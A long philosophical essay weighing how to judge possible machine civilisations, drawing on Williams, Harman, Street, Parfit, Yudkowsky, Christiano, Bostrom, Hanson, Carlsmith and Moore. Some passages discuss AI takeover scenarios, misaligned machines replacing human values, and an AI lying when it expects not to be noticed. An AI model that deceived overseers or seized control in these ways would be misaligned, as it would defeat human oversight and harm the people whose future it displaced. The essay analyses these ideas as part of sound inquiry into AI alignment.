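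Factual mistakes also count. The lecture *A Humanistic Discipline* (2020) discusses the work of the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined a man who believes a glass of petrol is gin. The man thinks he has a reason to drink it, but he does not. A civilisation might likewise spend centuries building monuments to please visitors who do not exist. Williams also counted failures of imagination, such as deciding to leave a job without picturing what that will do to one's family.

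Aims can also undermine each other. Suppose the machines of Future B want the humans to be satisfied and also want to serve the wishes the humans form for themselves. The easiest way to satisfy people is to teach them to want what is already available. The better the machines get at this, the less they achieve their other aim, because they have instilled more of the wishes they serve. A critic can point this out without appealing to any value that the machines do not hold.

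Internal criticism can expose quite deep moral errors. Street gives the example of someone who thinks that membership of an out-group is a reason to treat a person worse. If that belief would not survive a thorough comparison with his other values and the facts, it is mistaken by his own standards. Philosophers use the term *reflective equilibrium* for the end point of this process, when a person's judgements and principles have been adjusted until they fit together.

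A conflict between two aims does not show which should give way. A cruel regime with some lingering sympathy for its victims could become consistent either by ending the cruelty or by getting rid of the sympathy. *A Humanistic Discipline* attributes to Williams the view that rationality rules out false beliefs and bad deliberation but leaves our ends largely up to us. If he was right, a civilisation could withstand every criticism based on its own values and still be dreadful by human standards.

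### What relativism permits

People sometimes conclude from the variety of moral codes that we ought to judge every society by its own. Harman, though a relativist, found this kind of view implausible. He also doubted that it was even relativist, since a rule that everyone must follow the morality of their own society is itself universal.

Harman's own relativism rests on the view that a moral demand applies to people only if they accept it, or would accept it but for ignorance, bad reasoning or some mental defect such as confusion. He thinks informed and rational people can differ even in the most basic demands they accept. On Brandt's account, the Hopi did not accept as strong a prohibition on making animals suffer as most middle-class Americans did, and neither ignorance nor stupidity seemed to explain the difference. Harman also thinks some professional criminals can kill for gain without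 qualms or mistakes in reasoning, so in his view the demand not to kill does not apply to them.

Many people will take that last consequence as a refutation. One reply is to distinguish a reason that justifies an act from a motive that could move someone to do it. On this view, the criminals have a reason not to kill even though nothing in them responds to it. Harman objects that nobody has given evidence that the word "reason" has these two senses. But ordinary speakers seem to think that a murderer who feels no pull towards mercy had every reason to show it, and Harman's theory implies that they are mistaken or speaking loosely.

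Harman's later essay *Relativism Truth and Testing* describes a test he used with students. Martians land on earth. No human weapon can hurt them, they don't care about human beings at all, and they have no reason not to harm people. The question is whether it would still be wrong for them to do so. If moral demands depend on reasons in the way Harman thinks, it would not be wrong, because no demand against it applies to the Martians.

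The machines of Future D could be very like these Martians. If so, a follower of Harman could not accuse them of doing what they ought not to do, but he could still call them enemies and their arrival a catastrophe. Harman's restriction applies only to judgements about what an agent ought to do, so it still allows judgements about a situation. His relativism therefore does not make the machines' world any better by human standards.

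If Harman is right, we can't drop the phrase "by human standards" when we call a civilisation good or bad. He compares "wrong" with "tall". George may be tall for a man and short for a basketball player, but it makes no sense to ask whether he is simply tall. If the same holds for "good", then Future D may be good by its machines' values and bad by ours, with no further fact about whether it is good. This would rule out a stance-independent standard, but it would not give the machines' standard any authority over us.

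Relativism also complicates the use of idealised values. Suppose two people think they disagree about Future C. On a formula like Brandt's, one means that her own informed and impartial self would welcome it, and the other means that his would not. Both could be right, so they would not actually be disagreeing. Harman replies that speakers normally presuppose a shared morality and should stop talking this way if they discover they have none. That may be right about language, but one still wants to build Future C and the other wants to prevent it, and they can't both succeed.

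### The relativism of distance

Williams limited relativism in a different way, by distinguishing real from notional confrontations between outlooks. A confrontation is real if people could take up the other outlook and live by it without losing their grip on reality, and notional if they know about the other outlook but could not live by it. Nobody today can become a medieval samurai, for example, so our confrontation with that outlook is notional. Williams thought that in notional confrontations there is little point in calling the other outlook right or wrong, and he named this view the *relativism of distance*.

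Williams first argued for his relativism in 1974, and according to *A Humanistic Discipline* he hardly changed the argument afterwards. His one adjustment, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), was to make clear that the relativism holds only across historical time and not between cultures that exist side by side. He did not think it ruled out ethical knowledge. The Gifford lecture *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World* describes him as trying to reconcile relativism with a weak form of the view that such knowledge exists.

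Future A might be a real option for us, since people could grow into it from the lives they lead now. Our confrontation with Future D is about as notional as possible, because no human could adopt the machines' way of life and remain human, and perhaps none could even understand it. So it may seem that we should say nothing about whether Future D is good.

Unlike the samurai, who have already lived whatever we think of them, Future D will exist only if somebody builds it or fails to prevent it. A way of life can be too remote for us to adopt and still depend on our choice. A planner deciding whether to flood a valley, for example, cannot live as a trout, but she still has to decide about the valley. Williams's contrast was not designed for such a case.

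### The Darwinian dilemma

A stance-independent standard would avoid all these difficulties because it would apply to both humans and machines. Street's argument against such a standard begins with evolution's influence on what people value. Almost everyone thinks they have reason to help their children survive and to return favours. Creatures who thought the opposite would have left few descendants. If we had evolved as lions did, males might regard killing another male's offspring as the natural thing to do, and females might not hold it against them. If we had evolved like social insects, we might see our own survival as good only when it was useful to the community.

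Suppose there are also truths about value that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Street asks how these truths relate to the evolutionary pressures that shaped our attitudes. A believer in such truths can say they are unrelated. But then our values could be right only by an astonishing stroke of luck, like a boat reaching Bermuda with only the wind and tides to steer it.

The believer can also say that evolution favoured ancestors who could perceive the truth about value. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. People who cared for their children left more descendants because more of their children survived, and this would have happened whether or not caring for children was truly good. The explanation therefore doesn't need truths about value. Beliefs about cliffs are different, because we can't explain why they helped our ancestors without mentioning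 that there were cliffs and that people fell off them.

People can only test an inherited value against the facts and against other values that have the same history. Street makes this point in reply to the objection that humans have had thousands of years to reflect on their inherited values and correct them. She agrees that reflection has changed those values a great deal, but compares it to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

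She concludes that value depends on the attitudes of creatures who value things, and writes that before life began, "nothing was valuable". If she is right, the last column of the table is empty, and an outcome can be good only according to somebody's values.

*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out critics' common complaint that Street's argument proves too much, because it would also undermine the view that reasons for belief are independent of our attitudes. The claim that what I should believe about the weather depends on my attitudes is much harder to accept than the same claim about what I should do. Street accepts this extension in a note, so the complaint will persuade only those who find the extension absurd. They have a point, because her argument relies on judgements about which scientific explanation we have reason to believe.

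Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, replies that the dilemma gives believers in independent value nothing new to worry about. He considers two cases, one in which pain is usually bad and one in which it isn't. If it is, then evolution happened to push us towards a truth by making us dislike pain, and we can accept that luck. This reply makes the believer's position consistent, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't already know whether pain is usually bad to tell whether we were lucky. We are in the same position when we judge an alien civilisation.

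Pain is the best case for stance-independent value, and Street devotes a long argument to it. If a drug makes a patient enjoy a sensation he used to hate, it is hard to insist that the sensation is still bad for him. If we say that a sensation only counts as pain when the creature minds it, then its badness depends on an attitude. A defender of stance-independent value could grant this and make a more modest claim, that pain is bad because of how it feels to the creature that has it, whatever anyone, including that creature, *judges* about its value. On this view, if the machines of Future D suffered, their suffering would be bad even if their whole civilisation approved of it.

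Street says that any good causal explanation of our values, evolutionary or not, will raise the dilemma if it does not mention independent truths. Machines would therefore not escape the dilemma merely because they did not evolve. Engineers, competition or accident would have shaped their values, and anyone who claims that machines can see the truth about value would have to explain how.

### Eccentrics and convergence

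Parfit hoped that people would come to agree about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free of distorting influences. If they would still disagree deeply under those conditions, he thought, it would be hard to believe that any of them could recognise truths about what matters.

If he was right, the third and fourth standards might give the same verdicts, and we could use the considered agreement of reflective people as evidence of what is valuable independently of them. But agreement among humans is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share an evolutionary history that could have produced the agreement by itself. Agreement from machines with a different history would be much stronger evidence, provided they had not copied their conclusions from us.

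Street doubts that reflection would lead everyone to the same values. She defends the possibility of *ideally coherent eccentrics*, people with very strange values who have made no mistake of fact or logic. The most famous candidate is Parfit's example of a man with *Future Tuesday Indifference*. He cares about his future pleasure and pain except on Tuesdays, so he books an agonising operation for a Tuesday to avoid slight discomfort on a Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone.

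Parfit thought such a man plainly irrational. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post replying to Street, notes her point that his preferences change at midnight, so his earlier self is plotting against the man who wakes up on Tuesday. That looks like a fault even by his own standards. But if we remove the fault by supposing that he doesn't mind Tuesday's sensations when they come, then they are no longer pains on Street's definition, and he has nothing to fear from them. Either way, the example supports Parfit less than it first seemed to.

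It might still be irrational to care about an arbitrary line between Monday and Tuesday, but this objection would not apply to many alien civilisations. Machines that wanted as many paperclips as possible would treat all days, places and paperclips alike. Their values would be simpler and less arbitrary than ours, since most people care more about their own children than about others and would rather hear a good joke once than a thousand times. If we judged values by their simplicity, we might have to rank the machines' values above our own.

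So Future D could be a coherent eccentric on the scale of a planet. Parfit's followers would have to say that its machines are missing something that matters, even though they have all the facts and reason faultlessly, while Street would say that there is nothing for them to miss. The dispute is hard to settle by observation because nobody has observed an ideally coherent being. But anyone who plans to leave the future to intelligent machines, hoping they will discover the right values, is assuming that Parfit is right.

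### Value is fragile

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argues in *Value Is Fragile* that such a hope would almost certainly fail. He thinks a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human values reliably and in detail. He would be delighted by a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he could not imagine, but he argues that only a few value systems would produce one, and that most others would lead to something dull, such as a universe full of paperclips.

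Value is fragile, on this view, because it has several parts and losing just one can ruin the whole. A mind that lost only the dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. If it lost only the wish for feelings to be about something real, it might feel that it was making discoveries and helping friends without doing either. If it lost only the concern for experience, it might make real discoveries that nobody enjoyed, which is roughly Future E.

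This could be serious. Suppose a good future needs twenty features, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of surviving. The chance that all twenty survive is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. But a good future is this unlikely only if every feature is indispensable. If losing one made the future only somewhat worse, most of these futures would still be quite good. Some people do not share Yudkowsky's horror at the endlessly repeated experience, and might think it a fine outcome if it were blissful.

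The argument also works best for a single system that pursues one goal with overwhelming power. If many different machines had to compete and bargain, no one goal would take over, and a variety of activities could survive. That variety might keep the future from being dull, but it would not guarantee that the activities were worth anything, just as the great variety of parasites does not show that parasites are valuable.

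Yudkowsky argues that human boredom is a peculiarity of how we evolved, and that an efficient machine would explore for as long as that was useful and then repeat the best thing it had found. If its goal was to make more paperclips, it would have nothing to correct by its own standard. He thinks people overlook the danger because they imagine that any advanced mind would eventually see its mistake and get bored with paperclips.

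This argument openly relies on human values. The machines would not complain that their world was dull, as a human might. The argument can't show that human values are correct, and it isn't meant to. It gives people who hold those values a reason not to expect that randomly chosen values would produce a world they could admire. How random an automated civilisation's values would be is a separate question.

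### Whether it is parochial to use our own values

A critic may find it provincial to judge a civilisation far more advanced than our own, and may ask what right we have to do so. Bernal's educated Athenian might not have admired modern civilisation, but few of us regret that he had no say in it.

In this question, the word "advanced" conflates technical and social progress, which Anders rightly kept apart. Some people would therefore rather judge civilisations by something measurable, such as their technology or complexity. But being measurable doesn't make a property worth maximising. We could also measure how smooth a civilisation is, and nobody thinks we should maximise smoothness. If we choose complexity because we admire complicated things, we are still using our own values, and we are applying them badly, because on one common mathematical definition the most complex object is a string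 of random digits.

Whoever decides whether to create an automated civilisation must use some standard held at the time of the decision. They can't rely on the machines' values, because nobody holds those values until the machines exist. Different designs would also produce machines with different values, each of which might approve of its own creation, so letting the machines decide would require first choosing which machines to build. Someone who refuses to judge at all will leave the choice to less scrupulous people.

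This reply is sound, but people sometimes read too much into it. The standard has to be one that people hold now, but it does not have to be about them. Present human values can include concern for the well-being of alien machines and respect for ways of life that no human would choose, just as a village magistrate can give a stranger a fair hearing. Williams later defended judging from a human point of view more directly, but the decision-maker's problem arises even for someone who rejects that defence.

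We can hold a standard now and still be willing to revise it. We firmly believe that our ancestors were wrong about slavery, and it would be odd if we were the first generation to make no such mistake. That is a good reason to consult idealised values, the ones we would hold if we were better informed, as well as our present ones, and to be especially careful about outcomes that nobody could reverse. But we can only guess at what those idealised values are, and we have to use our present judgement to do it.

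We might also want our successors to be able to correct us, much as constitutions allow for amendments. In Future A those successors would be our descendants, but in Future D they would be machines that might replace everything we cared about and call it an improvement. Whether we should accept such a change as a correction depends partly on how they acquired the values they judge by.

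## Where an automated civilisation's values would come from

A machine civilisation could get its values from the people who designed it, from the human writing it learned from, or from a competition in which machines with other values lost. These influences can conflict. For example, a company might design a system to be honest but train it on writing that contains many lies, then have to sell it against a rival system that flatters its users.

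### Design

Designers can try to give a machine the right values, or they can build one that takes its aims from somebody else. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls a machine *aligned* if it is trying to do what its operator wants. Suppose a machine buys its operator apples because it thinks she likes them, when she prefers oranges. It is still aligned by his definition, and it will presumably buy oranges once she corrects it, whereas a machine that simply valued apples would have no reason to change.

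Future A needs machines that defer to people in this way. Their designers don't have to decide in advance what is worth doing, but the civilisation's values will then be no better than those of whoever gives the orders. An essay from the research organisation Forethought discusses the alternative of handing important moral decisions to machines, including whether the machines would reflect enough on ethics, whether the handover would help someone seize power, and whether it would lock in one set of values. Lock-in is a danger even if the machines work exactly as designed. For example, women might still be unable to vote if the Victorians had built their values into a machine that ran the world.

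A machine's designers may also not determine what it eventually values. *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects the first machine minds to be messy piles of connected parts with no separate component that holds the goal. What such a mind ends up pursuing will depend on how it resolves its internal conflicts. Its designers might approve of everything it does at first and be appalled by its behaviour years later, even if nobody has tampered with it.

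### Inheritance through culture and writing

Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Barnett argues in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that machines trained this way will largely share our social and moral concepts, even if they don't share our preferences. He would be happy to give them some control of the future, as he would human children. In *Analyzing the Moral Value of Unaligned AIs* he complains that people imagine an unaligned machine as a paperclip maximiser or a mind with random preferences. A machine trained on human writing would at least not start with random preferences.

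Understanding a value is different from caring about it. In the interview *Joe Carlsmith*, Dwarkesh Patel points out that GPT-4 understands human values and can explain why it would be bad to turn the galaxy into paperclips. But a con man often understands trust better than his victims do. To find out whether a machine cares about honesty, we would have to see what it does when lying would benefit it and it believes nobody will notice.

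Christiano thinks people who welcome machine descendants are picturing children, and that corporations would be just as accurate a comparison. He imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising profit, or some relic of profit that no longer serves any purpose. He thinks neither comparison is very good, but the corporate one shows why a human origin offers limited reassurance. A soft-drinks company is run to sell soft drinks, even though everyone who works there grew up in a human culture and most of them love their families.

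Human influence on machines' values may also fade, because the first machines learn from what people wrote, but later ones may learn mostly from what earlier machines wrote. Even a machine that absorbed human culture faithfully could have values we would reject, since people have long written admiringly about conquest.

### What competition might remove

A value can spread through competition without anyone choosing it, as long as creatures that have it leave more copies of themselves than creatures that don't. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worried about this in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). People enjoy humour, love, games, art, dancing and friendship for their own sake because these tastes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Bostrom saw no reason to be confident that such activities would keep helping.

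If it becomes possible to copy minds, the most numerous will be those that acquire the most hardware to run on, and these may be minds that never take time off. Bostrom imagined a world of ceaseless, repetitive work aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". He thought such a world would have lost most of what makes life good, even if the workers were conscious.

In another of his scenarios, consciousness disappears too. A man stops doing arithmetic because he can buy it from a company that does it better. Later he buys his conversation, and finally he lets a program make his personal decisions. Each purchase is sensible, and after each one he removes the part of his brain it replaces. In the end his affairs run very well, but he is no longer conscious to enjoy them. A civilisation could reach Future E this way without anyone deciding to. This requires that the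 programs work without experience and cost less than the brain they replace. If experience inevitably comes with the abilities that competition rewards, competition can't remove experience and keep those abilities.

Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, extends the worry to other features of human life, such as having a mind separate from everyone else's. He uses a 1967 experiment as his model, in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated the process. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat or do anything except reproduce, so the strands that copied themselves fastest took over. By Sotala's account, a strand of 4,500 units had shrunk to 220 after 74 generations.

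Sotala fears that technology will free minds from their constraints as the dish freed the RNA, and that most of what we value will turn out to be dispensable. The experiment shows what happens when an environment supplies everything and selects only for speed of copying. Most environments are more complex and allow more than one way to survive and reproduce, which is why bacteria haven't replaced elephants despite reproducing far faster. Whether our values would survive therefore largely depends on how closely an automated economy would resemble the dish.

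### Two populations

A small difference in growth can have a large effect if it lasts. Suppose two populations of machines start out the same size. One grows by 5 per cent a year and the other by 4 per cent, because it spends some of its income on music. After *t* years the slower one is (1.04/1.05)^*t* times the size of the other, which is about half after 72 years and a hundredth after about 480.

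The musicians' numbers have also grown, about 150-million-fold. Both populations would probably have run out of room long before then, and what happened next would depend on whether the larger one could take the musicians' share. If property were secure, the musicians could keep their share and go on playing indefinitely.

The calculation also assumes that music contributes nothing to growth. If musicians were more inventive or worked better together, the gap might close. And it assumes that tastes pass unchanged from one generation to the next, but a value that slows growth can survive if enough people convert to it. For example, if one in every two hundred of the fast growers took up music each year, and no musician ever gave it up, musicians would settle at slightly more than half of the population.

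The musicians could also save everything now, grow at 5 per cent like their rivals, and hold their concerts later. But they might never hold them, because whoever stops saving first falls behind. And they cannot wait at all if what they value is part of how they live and work, such as being conscious. Carlsmith's talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025) concentrates on this harder version of the problem, in which good values have an inherent disadvantage.

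The talk also discusses "locusts", rivals that devour resources in order to spread. A commenter replying to Carlsmith thinks defence is about 80 per cent likely to be easier than attack in space, and so estimates that ignoring locusts would lose roughly 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation. This assumes that the future loses all its value unless defence is easier, and none if it is. The 80 per cent is a guess, but the commenter is right that a peaceful civilisation doesn't have to grow as fast as its neighbours if it can keep them out.

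A more hopeful possibility is that competition itself would preserve some human values. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Beren, 2026) considers how they might survive in a world of many competing AIs. Competitors often do better by cooperating, and cooperation is easier among creatures that like one another. But a LessWrong commenter replying to the talk objects that a sufficiently capable machine can work out when to be friendly, curious or playful without valuing any of these things. Humans cooperate partly because they already care about their friends. If machines can get the benefits of cooperation by calculation, competition might preserve friendly behaviour without preserving friendship.

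### How coordination would change the result

If both populations agreed to spend the same share of their income on music, each would grow at 4 per cent and their relative sizes would stay as they were at the time of the agreement. An agreement after a century would keep the original musicians at about 28 per cent of the total, but one after 480 years at only about 1 per cent.

Everybody would also have to keep the agreement. If one group breaks away and goes back to growing at 5 per cent, it will catch up with everyone else combined in about 1,440 years, even if it starts at a millionth of their size. A civilisation that expects to last for millions of years can't ignore such a group just because it is small.

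For this reason Bostrom suggested a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can control evolution. The agency could be a suitable machine or a group of human minds running on computers. Sotala expects all attempts at such control to fail. If one succeeded, the civilisation's values would depend heavily on the singleton's values instead of on competition, so somebody would have had to get the singleton's values right. Weaker arrangements, such as secure property or a tax on the fastest growers, would need less central power but be easier to evade.

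### Fear of machines and fear of the future

Value drift is change over generations in what a population or its successors care about. The economist Robin Hanson thinks human values will drift a great deal even without AI. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he argues that human cultures are highly plastic and that, over the last hundred thousand years, they have changed at rates that roughly track technical and economic change. He adds that technical and economic change will probably become more than fifty times faster within the next century or so. He concludes that our descendants will soon have values very different from ours. If this happens fast enough, we will still be alive when it does, and our descendants will be more powerful than we are.

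Hanson compares this with the most dramatic fear about AI, in which a single machine rapidly improves itself, takes over the world and kills everyone. He says that machine would also be our descendant, made with metal and mathematics instead of sex and parenting. He grants that it would be less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans, who might otherwise retire and live off their investments. But he thinks such a retirement is far from assured even if their successors are human. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson attributes the readiness to treat machines as outsiders partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change.

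A reader of Hanson's post noted that he does not highlight that all humans die in only one of the two futures. Hanson asks people who trust human descendants more how sure they are that those descendants would spare the older generation. History gives some grounds for doubt, since humans have often killed the previous occupants of a place, though they have been less inclined to kill their own parents.

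Even if Hanson's comparison is right, it doesn't show that the fear is unreasonable. If our great-grandchildren were going to build a world we would find worthless, we might conclude that we should worry about them too. Hanson replies that people would have voted against most past changes if they had seen them coming, and that these changes may on balance have been progress. But we are the products of those changes, so our approval of them isn't surprising.

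### Biology, upbringing and speed

One reply to Hanson is that biology limits how far human values drift. In an exchange that Lantz recounts in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, says that the values people hold as means change a great deal, but that core values, such as experiencing happiness, have changed much less. She suggests that a machine could have any values, while humans are "grounded by being particular biological creatures". Hanson answers that the ancients cared little about happiness compared with us, and that anthropology has shown how extremely varied human values can be.

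There is evidence for both positions. Cultures differ enormously, but they vary within limits, and Sotala lists jokes, mourning, music, hospitality and cooking among the things that anthropologists find all over the world. But biology can limit drift only while it stays roughly the same. Once people can edit their genes or reprogram their desires, they can change those limits too. Grace's reply is therefore much more convincing about our grandchildren than about our descendants in a million years.

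Another difference is upbringing, in which parents teach their children and argue with them, and the children sometimes persuade the parents. Values can still change greatly over many generations, just as Latin became French even though each generation understood its parents. But upbringing ensures that new values have to win over people who started with the old ones. Somebody who cares how values change, as well as what they become, has a reason to prefer this to replacement by strangers. However, machines might acquire values in a similar way if people spent decades teaching them and arguing with them, so the objection is to how we might make machines rather than to machines as such.

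But persuasion takes time, and raising a child takes about twenty years however fast the economy grows. If change came fifty times faster than it does now, sixty years of adult life would contain as much change as three thousand years do at the present rate. Much of what parents taught their children would be out of date before the children grew up. As Hanson says, this speed weakens the case for trusting human descendants. It also gives people a good reason to want slower change, whether their successors are machines or their own grandchildren. Hanson fears that a world that votes to stop one change will vote to stop the next, until progress ends. That could happen, but people can also slow a change enough to argue about it without stopping it.

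### Unaligned machines as good successors

Some machines with values of their own might be worth having as successors. In *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?* (2018), Christiano calls an AI a *good successor* if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. This test is demanding because, if we score extinction as 0 and an aligned AI as 1, a good successor has to score above 0.9.

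Christiano guessed that letting unaligned machines flourish on their own terms would recover about 25 per cent of the value lost by failing to align them. He added that, after more thought, he might lower the figure to zero or raise it above 90 per cent. If 25 per cent is about right, a typical unaligned machine fails the test badly, though some kinds might pass.

Christiano also distinguishes whether a machine deserves moral concern from whether its goals are good. A conscious machine could deserve kindness even if its plans for the galaxy were terrible. He worries that compassionate people will confuse the two questions, especially once companies can build machines that are good at attracting sympathy.

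Christiano's best candidate for a good successor comes from a thought experiment that he admits is a hopeless way to build an AI. We simulate the earth, let evolution run until it produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, and then hand that civilisation control of the real world. Its members would have acquired their values much as we acquired ours, though they would not be trying to do what we want. Christiano doubts that a civilisation's worth depends on small details such as whether its planet is 10 per cent smaller. He also appeals to the golden rule, since we would want another civilisation to be as generous to us if our positions were reversed.

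This civilisation could be a good successor because its values are roughly ours and still not be aligned, just as a kind neighbour shares many of my values without trying to do what I want. A more serious problem is that we can learn little from the thought experiment about the machines people are likely to build, because companies will have trained them to do useful work rather than evolving them in a simulated world. Christiano himself would still much rather have an aligned AI, because it would let people go on thinking before they did anything irreversible.

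### How far the distrust extends

Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile implies that a small error in a machine's values could ruin the future. Carlsmith asks whether the same reasoning implies that other people's values could ruin it too. In his account, the reasoning rests on *extremal Goodhart*, the idea that two measures can agree in ordinary cases and diverge in extreme ones. Among ordinary pupils, for example, those with higher marks usually know more, but someone who will do anything for the highest mark may steal the answers. Likewise, an agent with slightly wrong values may do a lot of good in everyday life, but if it had the power to rearrange the universe, the result might be no better by our standards than a random arrangement.

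This argument gives no threshold below which a difference in values is harmless. By Yudkowsky's standards, even some of Carlsmith's friends would ruin the future, because they would welcome the endless repetition of one perfect experience. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, get on well with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, and the two groups give to many of the same charities. With unlimited power, however, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer to leave it empty.

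This distrust can extend even to one's own future self. A person's values change a little when she reads a book or falls in love. If any small difference in values is disastrous, she can trust only the person she is now to rule the universe. Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and he thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than a machine that turned it into paperclips. But anyone who accepts the premises about machines has to explain why the same premises don't apply to humans. One possible explanation is that human values would converge if people reflected on them, which Carlsmith calls a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

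How much people trust a machine to begin with may depend partly on temperament. Nielsen's *Notes on deep atheism* (2025) examines the basic distrust of the universe that Carlsmith's title refers to, and describes how personal tragedy or an encounter with nature's brutality can produce it. It also explores a more hopeful attitude, which Nielsen calls "optimistic cosmism". Either attitude can affect how much evidence a person demands before trusting a particular machine, though neither is evidence about what that machine will do.

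Carlsmith responds by questioning the assumption that one agent will have unlimited power. People have always had different values, and they live together partly because laws, rivals and the need for allies prevent any of them from reshaping the world alone. The problem with machines may therefore lie as much in the balance of power as in their values. But dividing power among many machines does little good if some care only about staples and the rest only about thumbtacks. Carlsmith concludes that agents with good values need enough power to protect those values, though they don't need to rule.

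A reply to the essay points out that ordinary population growth also adds people whose values differ from ours and reduces our share of power. Few of us would be better off if the earth had 800 million people instead of 8 billion. The commenter doubts that 80 billion agents would be worse for us than 8 billion humans, even if nine in ten of the agents were machines, unless the machines were warlike, stayed outside our culture or formed a coalition against us. That is a fair answer to the view that all differences in values are dangerous. But people have usually gained from population growth because the newcomers needed them as customers, colleagues and friends, and machines might not need us for anything.

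## Whether a world without experience has value

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a society more intricate and intelligent than anything on earth today, but with no one in it who is conscious or whose welfare matters morally. He called this society, which is Future E, "a Disneyland with no children". His earlier story about a man who bought his thinking from outside suppliers shows one way it could arise.

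Bostrom's description is persuasive partly because of its name. People build amusement parks for visitors, so an empty park is plainly a failure. An empty mountain range does not look like a failure in the same way, because nobody built it for visitors. The description also combines a lack of consciousness with a lack of welfare, but on some theories of well-being a creature could have welfare without being conscious.

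### Two worlds that nobody sees

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, could find nothing good "out of relation to human existence, or at least to some consciousness or feeling". He knew that people call beauty objective, but he took them to mean that one standard of beauty holds for all minds, not that anything could be beautiful if there were no minds. He also accepted that artists may work without thinking of their audience, and that scholars may care more about the growth of knowledge than about who has it. But he thought most people, once they saw the alternatives clearly, would agree that beauty and knowledge are worth pursuing only if they make human existence happier or more excellent.

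G. E. Moore replied to Sidgwick in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asked readers to imagine two worlds that no human being has ever seen or ever could. One is as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers and sunsets in perfect proportion, and the other is a heap of filth. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that we would have a duty to produce it if we could do nothing better. He granted that it would be better still with people there to enjoy it, but his argument against Sidgwick only required that its beauty add some value without them.

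This is an example of Moore's *method of isolation*, in which we ask whether a universe containing only one thing would be good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), the method keeps a thing's relations to other things from confusing our judgement of its intrinsic value, since a thing alone in a universe has no such relations. For example, it is normally hard to tell whether we value a clean river for itself or because people swim in it, so we imagine the river without the swimmers and judge it alone.

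However, Moore's method still requires someone to imagine the two worlds. Anyone who pictures the beautiful world enjoys the view, and Moore filled the other with whatever is "most disgusting to us", so the preference may come from the very reactions he wanted to exclude. He could reply that we learn about all value through our reactions, including the value of pleasure. But nobody has ever been in a position to find an unseen landscape good the way a swimmer finds a swim good while swimming.

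Isolation also removes Future E's past. The machines in Future E might keep humanity's libraries in perfect order. If a widow's ring can be valuable for its own sake because of its history, those libraries might be valuable as what humanity left behind. A universe that had never contained anything but the libraries would lack that history. So someone could see no value in Moore's beautiful world and still see some in Future E.

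### Moore's later doubts

In *The Ideal*, the sixth chapter of the same book, Moore called the value of unseen beauty "so small as to be negligible" compared with the value of being conscious of beauty. He wrote that the best things we know are states of consciousness, above all affection between people and the enjoyment of beautiful things. By 1912, in *Ethics*, he had implicitly given up even that small value, because he now thought that every intrinsic good includes some consciousness, and perhaps some pleasure. He also thought that nothing could be intrinsically bad without feeling, so an ugly world that no one experiences would be no worse than a beautiful one that no one experiences.

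On this later view, Future E has no intrinsic value, so it is a disaster only in comparison with the good lives that could have existed instead. A Future D whose machines suffered without relief would be worse, and a pessimist like von Hartmann might prefer E to all the others.

Sidgwick had gone further and concluded that pleasant consciousness is the only ultimate good. Moore replied with his principle of *organic unities*, that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose that enjoying an imaginary opera is worth 3, an unheard performance is worth 0, and combining the enjoyment with a real performance adds 5. The operas of Future E are then worth nothing, but they would be worth 8 if a conscious audience enjoyed them, even though the enjoyment alone is worth only 3.

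Experience could be necessary for a good world without being enough for one. Moore imagined a person who spends eternity enjoying splendid scenery and admirable friends that do not exist. He judged that universe greatly inferior to one where they do exist, partly because the person's beliefs are false.

### What could be good for a machine

A landscape can be worth preserving, but nothing is good *for* it, because well-being needs a subject. Suppose a machine in Future E spends ten years trying to prove a theorem and succeeds. Theories of well-being differ on whether its life has gone well.

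Hedonists hold that well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. On this view, the machine gained nothing from its proof and would have lost nothing by failing, because it feels neither pleasure nor pain. Some hedonists, however, define pleasure as an attitude, *being pleased that* something is so, rather than a feeling. If a machine can have that attitude without the feeling, their version of hedonism might imply that it can do well.

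On a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, whether or not she feels satisfied. A woman who wants her garden to outlast her gets her wish if it does, though she will never know. An unconscious machine that proves a theorem has therefore done well if it wanted the proof. It did want the proof if wanting is only a tendency to bring something about, but then a thermostat may also be doing well when it keeps a room at the set temperature. If wanting includes feeling drawn to something, an unconscious machine can't want anything.

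Counting desires that nobody feels raises another difficulty. Suppose a computer runs a million programs, each of which wants a counter to go up by one and gets its wish a thousand times a second. In a tenth of a second, the computer satisfies a hundred million desires, as many as a city of a million people satisfies in a day if each person gets a hundred wishes. A desire theorist can give stronger desires more weight. But if nobody feels the desires, their strength can only be something like how much a program will give up to satisfy them, and a programmer can set that as high as she likes.

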